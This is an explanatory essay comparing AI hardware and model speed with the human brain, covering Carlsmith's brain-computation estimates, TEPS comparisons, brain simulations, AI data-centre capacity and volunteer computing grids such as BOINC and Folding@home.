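The gap between machines and people is much smaller in writing speed than in clock speed. Erdil estimates that a fast typist writes about one word a second and that a language model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20. The usual rule of three-quarters of a word per token gives 37 words, so the model is 20 to 40 times as fast as the typist. The HC1 writes almost 13,000 words a second, but it runs a much smaller model than the best ones available. Erdil estimates that computers are at least ten billion times as fast as people at multiplying 32-bit integers.

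Words per second is also a poor measure of how good the words are. A commenter calculates that a model could write 18,000 lines of code an hour at 50 tokens a second, easily 100 times as many as an average programmer, but adds that models at the time could produce little besides routine code. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but programmers still spend much of their time deciding what code to write and finding out why it doesn't work.

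The time a model takes to finish a task is the number of tokens it has to write in sequence multiplied by the time per token, plus any time spent waiting for other programs or people. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 180,000 tokens in an hour. If it needs more than that for a task that a person finishes in an hour, it is slower than the person at that task, even though it writes much faster.

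Increasing speed often reduces quality. Erdil points out that a model with fewer layers produces tokens faster but usually gives worse answers. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, but he considers GPT-4 the faster thinker on difficult tasks, because a system that can't solve a problem doesn't save any time on it. If raw speed were enough, he argues, a calculator would count as a faster thinker than GPT-4. Sandberg (2018), in a paper on the effects of faster computation, also warns that fast decisions may rest on too little data.

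A more informative comparison uses the hardest tasks that both the model and a person can do. One commenter estimates that on such tasks the language models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Chess shows that machines aren't always faster on such tasks. In 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but chess programs on ordinary computers were weaker. According to Erdil, those programs could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. A commenter doubts that extra time would have been enough, since people also play better with more time and were better at choosing which moves to analyse. Either way, the programs weren't faster than people at playing top-level chess, even though they examined far more positions per second.

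Some work also includes physical steps that faster thinking doesn't speed up. One commenter imagines an AI that designs engines and does ten years of design work in a day. After each round of design, a factory needs a month to make prototypes and engineers need another month to test them. Ten rounds take about 20 months instead of 100 years. The project runs about 60 times as fast although the thinking runs 3,650 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking would save only ten more days.

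Another commenter replied that a very fast AI would write better simulations and choose projects that need few physical tests. That would help in designing engines, which engineers can already simulate fairly well. It would probably help less in medicine, where simulations of the body are much less reliable and some experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

### One fast mind or many copies

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster, and a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds. In the post's example, a person looking for a fact on the internet at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they had a good way to divide the search.

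A mind at ten times normal speed can also do the work of ten people by doing their tasks one after another, without having to explain anything to colleagues. The post therefore suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group. A group might still do better if its members have different knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

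The history of science gives some reason to doubt that adding minds speeds up progress proportionally. A commenter under the post counted significant advances from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter thought this was because scientists can't keep up with each other's results. But a physicist in the same discussion pointed out that the easy experiments in a field come first. After the early work on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, each new experiment was much harder than the last. The decline could have either cause, so it is weak evidence about what a million AI researchers would achieve. Bostrom also notes that copies of a program could regularly share everything they learn, which human scientists can't do.

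Operators can't freely trade copies of a model for speed. One commenter treats hardware that could run 9,302 minds at human speed as equivalent to hardware for 74 minds at 125 times that speed, but an H100 doesn't allow that exchange. It can serve Llama 2 7B to 295 users at full speed, and if 294 of them stop, the last one still gets only 240 tokens a second. A developer who wants one very fast mind has to use more chips or build different ones.

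The number of copies a data centre can run depends mainly on throughput, which means total FLOP/s, total memory bandwidth and enough memory for each copy's conversation. The speed of one copy depends on how long each token takes and how many tokens it has to write in sequence. Clock speed affects both, but for one copy on a GPU it often matters less than memory bandwidth and the delays between chips.

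Erdil thinks throughput is the better guide to what AI could do. If all AI systems together did far more arithmetic than all people, he writes, there would be a good case that AI thinks faster than people in an important sense. A commenter disagrees, arguing that history speeds up only if individual minds do, and that at 10 to 100 times human speed, a decade or more of thinking would fit into a year. The commenter seems right about research in which each result determines the next question, because a million copies of an AI can't start on that question until the result is in.

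## How much computation would match a human brain?

The human brain can do everything that the working definition of AGI requires, so people have often used it to judge how much computation would be enough. Their estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and much of that spread comes from their asking different questions.

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that the brain can do, given the right software. In a summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge but has only a steel one to study. That person could work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, and that number would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His estimates are therefore neither a minimum nor a measurement of what the brain "really"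 computes.

### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through its synapses. If their combined effect is strong enough, it sends out an electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels along a branching fibre to thousands of other neurons. Carlsmith's main method, which he calls mechanistic, is to estimate the arithmetic needed to model what happens each time a spike reaches a synapse:

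FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per synaptic event

The low and high rows of the table use the ends of his ranges, and the middle row uses a value near the middle of each.

| | Synapses | Average spikes per second | FLOP per event | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

One FLOP per event is enough for the simplest model, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to a running total in the receiving neuron. A hundred FLOPs per event would allow a more complicated model. A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Dividing the same whole-brain totals among roughly 10^11 neurons gives between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper figure would be enough for equations that track the currents through a neuron's membrane, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects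 many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

His firing rates are lower than in many other estimates. Neurons can fire 100 times a second or more, but most are quiet most of the time. If the average were 100, the formula would give 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s.

The brain also changes its synapses as it learns, and its cells influence each other in other ways, for example through slowly spreading chemicals and local electric fields. Carlsmith's best guess is that modeling all of this would add little to the total computation, because many of the processes involved in learning are slower than spikes, and the other kinds of signal are slower, less precise or less common. He leaves open that they may be important to thought.

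The range could still be far too low. If a model has to update every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, even the simplest version needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One group trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and Carlsmith calculates that using such a network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

The estimate could also be too high, because counting events inside a machine can greatly overstate the useful work it does. An H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.755 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch on each cycle and every switch counts as one operation, the chip does 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, about 14,000 times its actual rate of 16-bit arithmetic. Someone who studied the chip without knowing its purpose might make this mistake, and neuroscientists are in a somewhat similar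 position with the brain. Noise and redundancy among neurons may also make it unnecessary to model each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number more convincing than the reasons for a higher one.

### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer could match its detection of edges and motion with about 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 calculations a second.

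Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. By Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate, neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells more fully need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone. That is at least as much as the low end of his range for the entire brain, so either that low end is wrong or the networks do far more arithmetic than the retina's function requires. The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain, ranging from 1,000 to 1,000,000 depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

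The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, gives another estimate. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that pace the network uses 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case then takes two steps:

1. The network makes mistakes that people don't, so he allows 100 times as much computation for truly human-level recognition, or 10^12 FLOP/s.
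2. He assumes that this kind of recognition takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task therefore uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

He calls both the factor of 100 and the 1% share "very made-up", so the result adds little support to the mechanistic method's estimate, even though the two agree.

### An upper limit from energy

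The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. A 20-watt brain could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

If a computer erased only one bit per FLOP, it could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's energy. Ordinary arithmetic erases more bits, so Carlsmith puts the limit lower, at about 10^21 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 10^19 FLOP/s for multiplication done the way today's circuits do it.

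In theory, a computer can do arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, so the limit isn't strict. What the brain does might take more FLOP/s to reproduce than its energy use suggests. Several experts told Carlsmith that this was very unlikely, since living cells use far more energy than the minimum.

### Carlsmith's conclusions

Carlsmith's fourth method starts from how much information the brain moves. One such estimate, from his adviser Paul Christiano, compares the brain with Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. Christiano found that the brain seemed to have no more communication capacity than the chip, which might mean it has no more computational capacity either. Another estimate uses traversed edges per second (TEPS).

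| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, from TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. These estimates still allow a substantial chance that the requirement falls between the two figures, which are six orders of magnitude apart.

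These are the careful judgements of one person, Carlsmith, who is a philosopher by training. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that they weren't a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He adds that researchers still can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally. Until they can, nobody can settle how much arithmetic it takes to match one synaptic event.

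### Matching abilities and copying a brain

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a particular brain closely enough for the simulation to behave as the original would. Their estimates were about 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of neurons and their spikes, 10^22 for one that also includes electrical activity within each neuron, and 10^25 for one that tracks the chemistry inside the cells.

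The lowest of these figures, 10^18 FLOP/s, is still 1,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15. The formula gives 10^18 for 10^15 synapses if the program updates each one every millisecond at one FLOP per update. A program that computed only when a spike arrived would need about 10^15 FLOP/s if each synapse received one spike per second.

The larger figures estimate the computation needed to copy what the brain does internally, rather than to match its abilities. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers in their head uses 10^16 FLOP. A faithful copy of the brain would have to do all of that computation, but a calculator needs only one multiplication. An accurate enough copy would have the original's abilities, so the computation needed for copying is an upper limit on the computation needed to match them. Less may be enough, because an AI system could match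 a person at every task without reproducing anything that happens in a neuron.

AGI only has to match the brain's abilities, which is a reason to give Carlsmith's range more weight than the emulation figures. But the emulation figures would become relevant if nobody could find another way to get the same abilities, or if an apparently minor chemical process turned out to matter.

### The brain in traversed edges per second

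In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), the group compares brains and computers by how much information they move. With neurons as points and synapses as links, each spike through a synapse counts as one traversal, so the calculation is the mechanistic formula without the last factor:

TEPS = synapses × spikes per second

AI Impacts estimates that the human brain, with 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), which implies average firing rates of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. An advantage of TEPS is that it doesn't require converting synaptic events into arithmetic operations.

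The estimate also counts only communication between neurons, not within them, and assumes that neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as those that fire rarely. It treats a spike as no more informative than a step along a link, although the exact timing of a spike might carry extra information. AI Impacts doesn't expect timing to change the result much, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit to the message.

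When AI Impacts published its estimate, the fastest machine on the Graph500 benchmark reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS, near the bottom of its estimated range for the brain. By June 2025, Japan's Fugaku reached about 2.04 × 10^14, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025). Later that year, NVIDIA reported 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS on 8,192 H100s in a Dallas data centre. That system still ranked first in June 2026, ahead of LineShine and Fugaku, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings by MEXT, Japan's science ministry.

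The H100 record is 23 times the low end of AI Impacts' range for the brain and about two-thirds of the high end. By this measure, the cluster moves information at roughly the brain's rate.

The graph in the record benchmark run had 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion links. The brain has about a twentieth as many points (neurons) but five to nine times as many links (synapses). Labelling one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits, so a plain list of where every synapse leads would fill between 0.8 and 1.5 petabytes. The 8,192 chips have about 0.66 petabytes of memory in total. They could follow links as fast as a brain does, but they couldn't hold the brain's graph without compressing it. Compression might well be possible, because many of the brain's connections are between nearby neurons.

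AI Impacts also converted its figure into FLOP/s. As Carlsmith describes, the group found that eight top supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and multiplied the brain's TEPS by that ratio. The result is in the last row of the table of estimates. The TEPS figure is more useful without this conversion, because the ratio depends on how engineers build computers. Fugaku's 442 petaFLOP/s on the HPL benchmark works out at about 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS, and using that ratio would quadruple the estimate without any new evidence about the brain.

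### Objections to measuring brains this way

Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimates don't depend on synapses doing arithmetic. A common objection is that a synapse releases chemicals that open channels in the next cell, which is nothing like adding two floating-point numbers. But air doesn't do arithmetic either, and the FLOP/s a computer needs to forecast the weather well are still a meaningful quantity. A stronger objection is that neuroscientists don't yet know which details of a synapse a model has to include, whereas meteorologists know the equations for air and can check their forecasts.

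A person who needs ten seconds for one multiplication performs 0.1 FLOP/s, which is much slower than a pocket calculator. One explanation is that the brain's circuits and connections are specialized for particular tasks and can't be put to other uses at will. AI Impacts notes that a brain can't run the Graph500 benchmark because its signals follow only its existing connections, while a computer can load any graph that fits in memory. Comparing brains with computers therefore gives some idea of what a computer needs to do a brain's work, but a brain couldn't do the work of a 10^15-FLOP/s computer.

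The hardest objection to answer is that the brain stores its memories in the same synapses that process its signals, while a computer has to move data between memory and arithmetic units. Carlsmith deals with this by assuming a machine has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and he warns readers not to conclude from his figures that any actual computer is powerful enough. The table shows how much that assumption matters for a program that models every synapse, if each synapse takes one byte to store and each arriving spike requires one byte of memory traffic.

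| Resource | Amount needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 10^13 to 10^15 bytes a second | 3 to 300 |
| Memory | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 1,250 to 12,500 |

One H100 has enough arithmetic capacity for Carlsmith's central estimate, but storing the synapses would take more than a thousand H100s. The bandwidth row is also optimistic, since the bytes would be scattered through memory. A program that matched the brain's abilities differently might need far less memory, but if it had to store something for each synapse, the popular claim that one H100 equals one brain would be wrong by a factor of at least a thousand.

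### Is the brain more efficient than a chip?

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as the brain. If both do 10^15 operations a second, the brain uses a thirty-fifth of the energy per operation.

Whether the brain or the H100 performs more FLOP per joule depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computation, which is one of the most uncertain numbers in the subject. The H100 would be about three times as efficient as the brain if the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, but the brain would be 3,500 times as efficient as the H100 if it performs 10^17.

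The brain has a much clearer advantage in moving information. The 8,192 chips used for the Graph500 record draw up to 5.7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. On AI Impacts' figures, they use 13,000 to 450,000 times as much energy per traversed edge as the brain does. Some of the extra energy is needed because the chips can follow any graph and so have to look up where each link leads, whereas each link in the brain is a physical fibre.

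The writer Jake Cannell has argued that the brain is close to the practical physical limits of energy efficiency. If he is right, chips that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room to improve on it. Yudkowsky had earlier argued the opposite, estimating that one synaptic operation uses about 1.5 × 10^-14 joules, more than a million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit.

Cannell argues that the minimum energy for one bit is the wrong comparison, because a synaptic operation handles several bits' worth of information and must be reasonably reliable, which takes more energy. In addition, most of the brain's energy goes into sending signals over a distance. He estimates the minimum energy for this by treating a wire as a chain of tiny steps, each of which needs roughly the one-bit minimum to pass a bit along.

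Critics of his essay focused on the wires. Electrical cables and optical fibres can carry a bit a long way without using the same energy again for every nanometre, so the chain of steps doesn't give a fundamental limit. The chain may still be a fair description of very thin, densely packed wires, which a machine as compact as the brain would need.

The critics seem right that physics allows a computer far more efficient than the brain. Cannell's argument works better as a warning that such a computer may be hard to build, because wiring would use a large part of any brain-like machine's energy. Neither argument changes the FLOP/s estimate much. At Yudkowsky's figure for the energy of a synaptic operation, 20 watts could power about 1.3 × 10^15 operations a second, near the top of Carlsmith's range for spikes arriving at synapses.

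### Brain simulations on supercomputers

Researchers have been simulating networks roughly the size of a human brain for two decades. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons, which took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors. Carlsmith reports that storing the strengths of the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much space, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step.

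In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer in Japan to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain, connected by 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. A later simulation on the same machine covered 68 billion neurons, as many as in a human cerebellum, the densely packed region at the back of the brain. By 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai had simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a whole human brain, on 14,012 graphics chips.

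| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 processors, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | 4,300,000 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 |
| K computer, cerebellum | 68 billion | trillions | 578 |
| 14,012 graphics chips, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 65 to 120 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 |

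The K computer sustained 10.5 petaFLOP/s on HPL, according to MEXT, so it could have done 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in 40 minutes. The mechanistic formula gives only about 10^16 FLOP for a second of activity in the 2013 network, even with ten spikes a second and 100 FLOP per event. The formula omits some work, such as updating each neuron between spikes, but that is unlikely to explain a 2,500-fold difference. The machine probably spent most of its time fetching data from memory and passing spikes between processors.

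The Fugaku simulation in the last row has far fewer neurons because it models each one in much more detail, including how signals spread through its branches. It used most of the machine and still ran about 32 times slower than real time. The human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the model. If the computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain this way in real time would take a machine with a peak of about 10^23 FLOP/s. That is ten times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^22 FLOP/s for a model at a similar level of detail, but the actual gap is smaller because real programs use only part of a machine's peak.

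The largest simulation of 2026 by number of neurons seems to be LineShine's, which also has 86 billion. It ran at 0.024 exaFLOP/s, 24 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but that rate doesn't show how long it took to simulate one second.

None of these networks can do what a brain of the same size does. Nobody has a map of every connection in a human brain, so the researchers fill in most of the wiring from statistics about which kinds of neuron connect to which. A network wired this way can produce realistic patterns of activity, but it has none of the memories or skills stored in a person's synapses. A simulation can therefore lack the necessary software even when it has enough neurons and hardware.

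### Running a mind and training one

Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is the computation needed to run a system that already has the brain's abilities. Training such a system usually takes much more. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which trained on about 5 million games against itself. A person playing twelve one-hour games a day would need more than 1,100 years to play that many.

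If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10^24 FLOP since birth. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes more, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This doesn't necessarily mean that training a human-level AI should already be cheap.

But people learn from far less data than today's AI systems do. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would have heard about 1.6 billion words by the age of 30, while a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed about 7.5 trillion words. People also see, touch and move, so words are only part of their experience. They also start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 10^24 figure leaves out whatever evolution contributed.

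Suppose that a program which needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run required 1,000 times as much experience as a 30-year-old has had to become as capable. Running it for that long would take about 10^27 FLOP, and adjusting its weights along the way would bring the total to about 3 × 10^27. One H100 could run the finished program in real time if memory weren't a problem, but training it at the chip's peak rate would take almost 100,000 years. The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration. The real factor is unknown and depends on how efficiently the training method uses data.

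## What supercomputers, AI data centres and volunteer grids achieve

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, the fastest supercomputer has the arithmetic capacity of about 2,200 brains, and the largest AI data centre has the capacity of almost 3 million. Volunteers' home computers briefly had a combined capacity of about 2,400 brains in 2020. But these figures mix different precisions and ways of counting, and a large total doesn't mean that the machines can all work on one task.

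### Capacity in brain-equivalents

The supercomputer figures in the table, reported by Tom's Hardware, are sustained rates on HPL, the 64-bit benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of AI data centres in H100-equivalents, each defined in its *Methodology* as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the H100's dense peak on 8-bit numbers. The 2020 peak of Folding@home, a volunteer grid that simulates proteins, comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The last three columns show each figure divided by a low, middle and high value from Carlsmith's range for the brain.

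| System | Date | Precision | FLOP/s | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Nov 2026 | FP64, sustained | 2.198 × 10^18 | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 | Tom's Hardware |
| El Capitan | Nov 2026 | FP64, sustained | 1.809 × 10^18 | 181,000 | 1,810 | 18 | Tom's Hardware |
| Frontier | Nov 2026 | FP64, sustained | 1.353 × 10^18 | 135,000 | 1,350 | 14 | Tom's Hardware |
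| Aurora | Nov 2026 | FP64, sustained | 1.012 × 10^18 | 101,000 | 1,010 | 10 | Tom's Hardware |
| JUPITER Booster | Nov 2026 | FP64, sustained | 1.0 × 10^18 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Tom's Hardware |
| Whole TOP500 | Nov 2026 | FP64, sustained | 1.957 × 10^19 | 1.96 million | 19,600 | 196 | Tom's Hardware |
| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100-equivalents) | Nov 2026 | FP8, peak | 2.92 × 10^21 | 292 million | 2.9 million | 29,200 | Epoch AI |
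| Stargate Abilene (1,019,000) | Nov 2026 | FP8, peak | 2.02 × 10^21 | 202 million | 2.0 million | 20,200 | Epoch AI |
| New Carlisle (818,000) | Nov 2026 | FP8, peak | 1.62 × 10^21 | 162 million | 1.6 million | 16,200 | Epoch AI |
| Prometheus (770,000) | Nov 2026 | FP8, peak | 1.52 × 10^21 | 152 million | 1.5 million | 15,200 | Epoch AI |
| Fairwater Atlanta (769,000) | Nov 2026 | FP8, peak | 1.52 × 10^21 | 152 million | 1.5 million | 15,200 | Epoch AI |
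| Folding@home, peak | Apr 2020 | Mixed, estimated | 2.43 × 10^18 | 243,000 | 2,430 | 24 | Epoch AI |
| Folding@home | Mar 2023 | Mixed, estimated | 2.98 × 10^16 | 2,980 | 30 | 0.3 | Project total |
| BOINC projects | Aug 2026 | Mixed, average | 1.52 × 10^16 | 1,520 | 15 | 0.15 | Project total |

In the table, Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns, has about 1,300 times the FLOP/s of LineShine, but the figure for Colossus 2 is a peak 8-bit rate and the one for LineShine is a sustained 64-bit rate. At peak 16-bit rates, the ratio is about 130, because LineShine's chips do four times as many operations in 16 bits as in 64, and an H100 does half as many in 16 bits as in 8.

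How Colossus 2 compares with LineShine at 64-bit precision depends on which chips Colossus 2 contains. If it contained actual H100s, whose matrix units each do 67 trillion 64-bit floating-point operations a second per chip, its 64-bit peak would be 36 times LineShine's. If the same 8-bit capacity came from Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, its 64-bit peak would be only twice LineShine's.

Nobody knows what numerical precision a program that matched the brain would need. Synapses are noisy, so 8 or 16 bits may well be enough for much of the work. If so, the supercomputer figures are too low. The data-centre figures are too high for real programs, which don't keep every arithmetic unit busy all the time. Epoch AI assumes that training uses about 30% of the 8-bit peak, which would reduce the estimate for Colossus 2 from 2.9 million brains to about 900,000.

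Memory reduces the number of brains a machine could run far more than utilisation does. At one byte per synapse, a brain takes up 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, enough for 13 to 130 brains rather than 2,200. With 80 billion bytes for each H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 could hold 120 to 1,200 brains rather than 2.9 million. Copies of the same program could share some of that memory, as users of a language model share its weights, but individuals with different memories couldn't share as much.

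### Measuring a data centre from outside

Data-centre operators often don't disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their cooling equipment, which usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Its researchers use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the building can get rid of, and from that how much power the computers can draw. They then work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time and divide the total power by the power each chip needs.

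At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost the same figure as in a permit document. Other sites are harder to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside, and a building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no visible sign of them. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), only about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

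The estimates also go out of date quickly. Between early November 2026 and the end of that month, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. Its estimate in H100-equivalents rose by a third, from 1.11 million to 1.475 million.

A data centre isn't necessarily one computer. Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Several customers may also share a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so the site's total is an upper limit on the hardware that any one training run could use there.

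ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives a total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents for the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in November. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That implies about 34 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with a range of 20 to 53 million. The estimate is plausible, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

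Thirty-four million H100-equivalents have a combined peak of about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, that matches 68 million brains, less than 1% of the world's population. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, it matches 6.8 billion, not far below the number of people alive, and at 10^17 it matches 680,000. The uncertainty about the brain's computation is therefore much larger than the uncertainty about the hardware.

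### Why the TOP500 misses the largest machines

None of the five data centres in the table is in the TOP500's top ten, although each would probably rank there if it ran HPL on most of its chips. The ranking includes only machines with an HPL result, and few AI companies submit one. Microsoft did for Eagle, which is in seventh place.

AI companies probably see little benefit in taking part. LineShine's run took four and a half hours, during which the whole machine did nothing else. An AI company would be unable to train models or serve paying customers during that time, and would get a score for 64-bit arithmetic, which its models hardly use. Competitors would also learn from the score how much hardware the company has.

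The ranking has become almost static as a result. According to Tom's Hardware, only 27 of the 500 machines in the November 2026 edition were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The combined performance of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months, which would mean a doubling in about eight years if it continued. The largest AI data centre, on the other hand, has doubled in capacity every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. (One slow half-year isn't a trend, and the June edition had brought in LineShine, the new leader.)

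AI companies are also buying the parts that supercomputers need. ITPro reports that memory and other components have become hard to get, and quotes TOP500's organisers as estimating that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The organisers describe a shift "from capability systems to capacity systems". In supercomputing, a capability system uses the whole machine for one very hard problem, while a capacity system runs many smaller jobs at the same time. The term "capacity system" fits a data centre that serves millions of users, but not one that trains a single model on tens of thousands of chips.

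### How a volunteer grid works

In a volunteer grid, a central server divides a large job into work units, each small enough for one home computer. Volunteers install a program that downloads a unit, works on it when the computer is idle, and sends back the result. The computers don't need to communicate with each other, so slow connections matter little. If a volunteer switches off their machine, the server can give the unit to someone else.

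The most widely used software for volunteer grids is BOINC, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2002. The group had previously run SETI@home, which searched radio signals from space for signs of intelligent life. BOINC projects now look for pulsars, large prime numbers and possible drugs, among other things. All these jobs split naturally into pieces that don't depend on each other.

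Some SETI@home volunteers sent in made-up results or cheated in other ways to climb the project's ranking of contributors. BOINC therefore checks results before giving credit for them, often by sending the same unit of work to two computers and comparing the answers, which doubles the computation needed. Phones can also take part, but by default only while they are charging, connected to Wi-Fi and at least 90% full.

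On 13 August 2026, BOINC had 130,853 active computers, which together averaged 15.2 petaFLOP/s, or about 116 billion FLOP/s each. About 230 H100s match that total at their peak speed on 32-bit numbers, so four or five racks of AI chips could replace the entire grid for work that suits them. BOINC would rank about 139th among supercomputers.

### A long simulation made of short ones

Protein folding looks poorly suited to a volunteer grid. A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a particular shape, typically over milliseconds. As with metals, simulating one millisecond takes about a trillion steps in sequence, which home computers can't divide among themselves.

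Folding@home gets around this by using a property of proteins. A folding protein spends most of its time (nearly 96% in some cases) in one of several intermediate shapes, and changes quickly from one to another. Once it has been in one shape long enough, what it does next hardly depends on how it got there, so researchers can study each change separately.

Suppose an unfolded protein has a one in a thousand chance of folding in any period of 100 nanoseconds. A single simulation would have to cover about 100 microseconds, on average, to show the protein folding once. But if 10,000 volunteers' computers each simulate 100 nanoseconds, about ten of the simulations will show it folding. Researchers can use that share to estimate how long folding usually takes, even though no single computer has simulated anything close to that long.

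Real proteins have many intermediate shapes, so the researchers build a Markov state model, a table of the probabilities of moving from each shape to every other in a fixed interval. The steps are:

1. Volunteers run short simulations from different starting shapes.
2. The researchers group similar shapes into states and count how often the simulations move from one state to another.
3. They start new simulations from states that they have found but not yet explored well.
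4. They use the finished table to calculate what happens over much longer times.

If p(0) lists the share of proteins in each state at the start, and T is the table of probabilities, the shares after n intervals are:

p(n) = p(0) × Tⁿ

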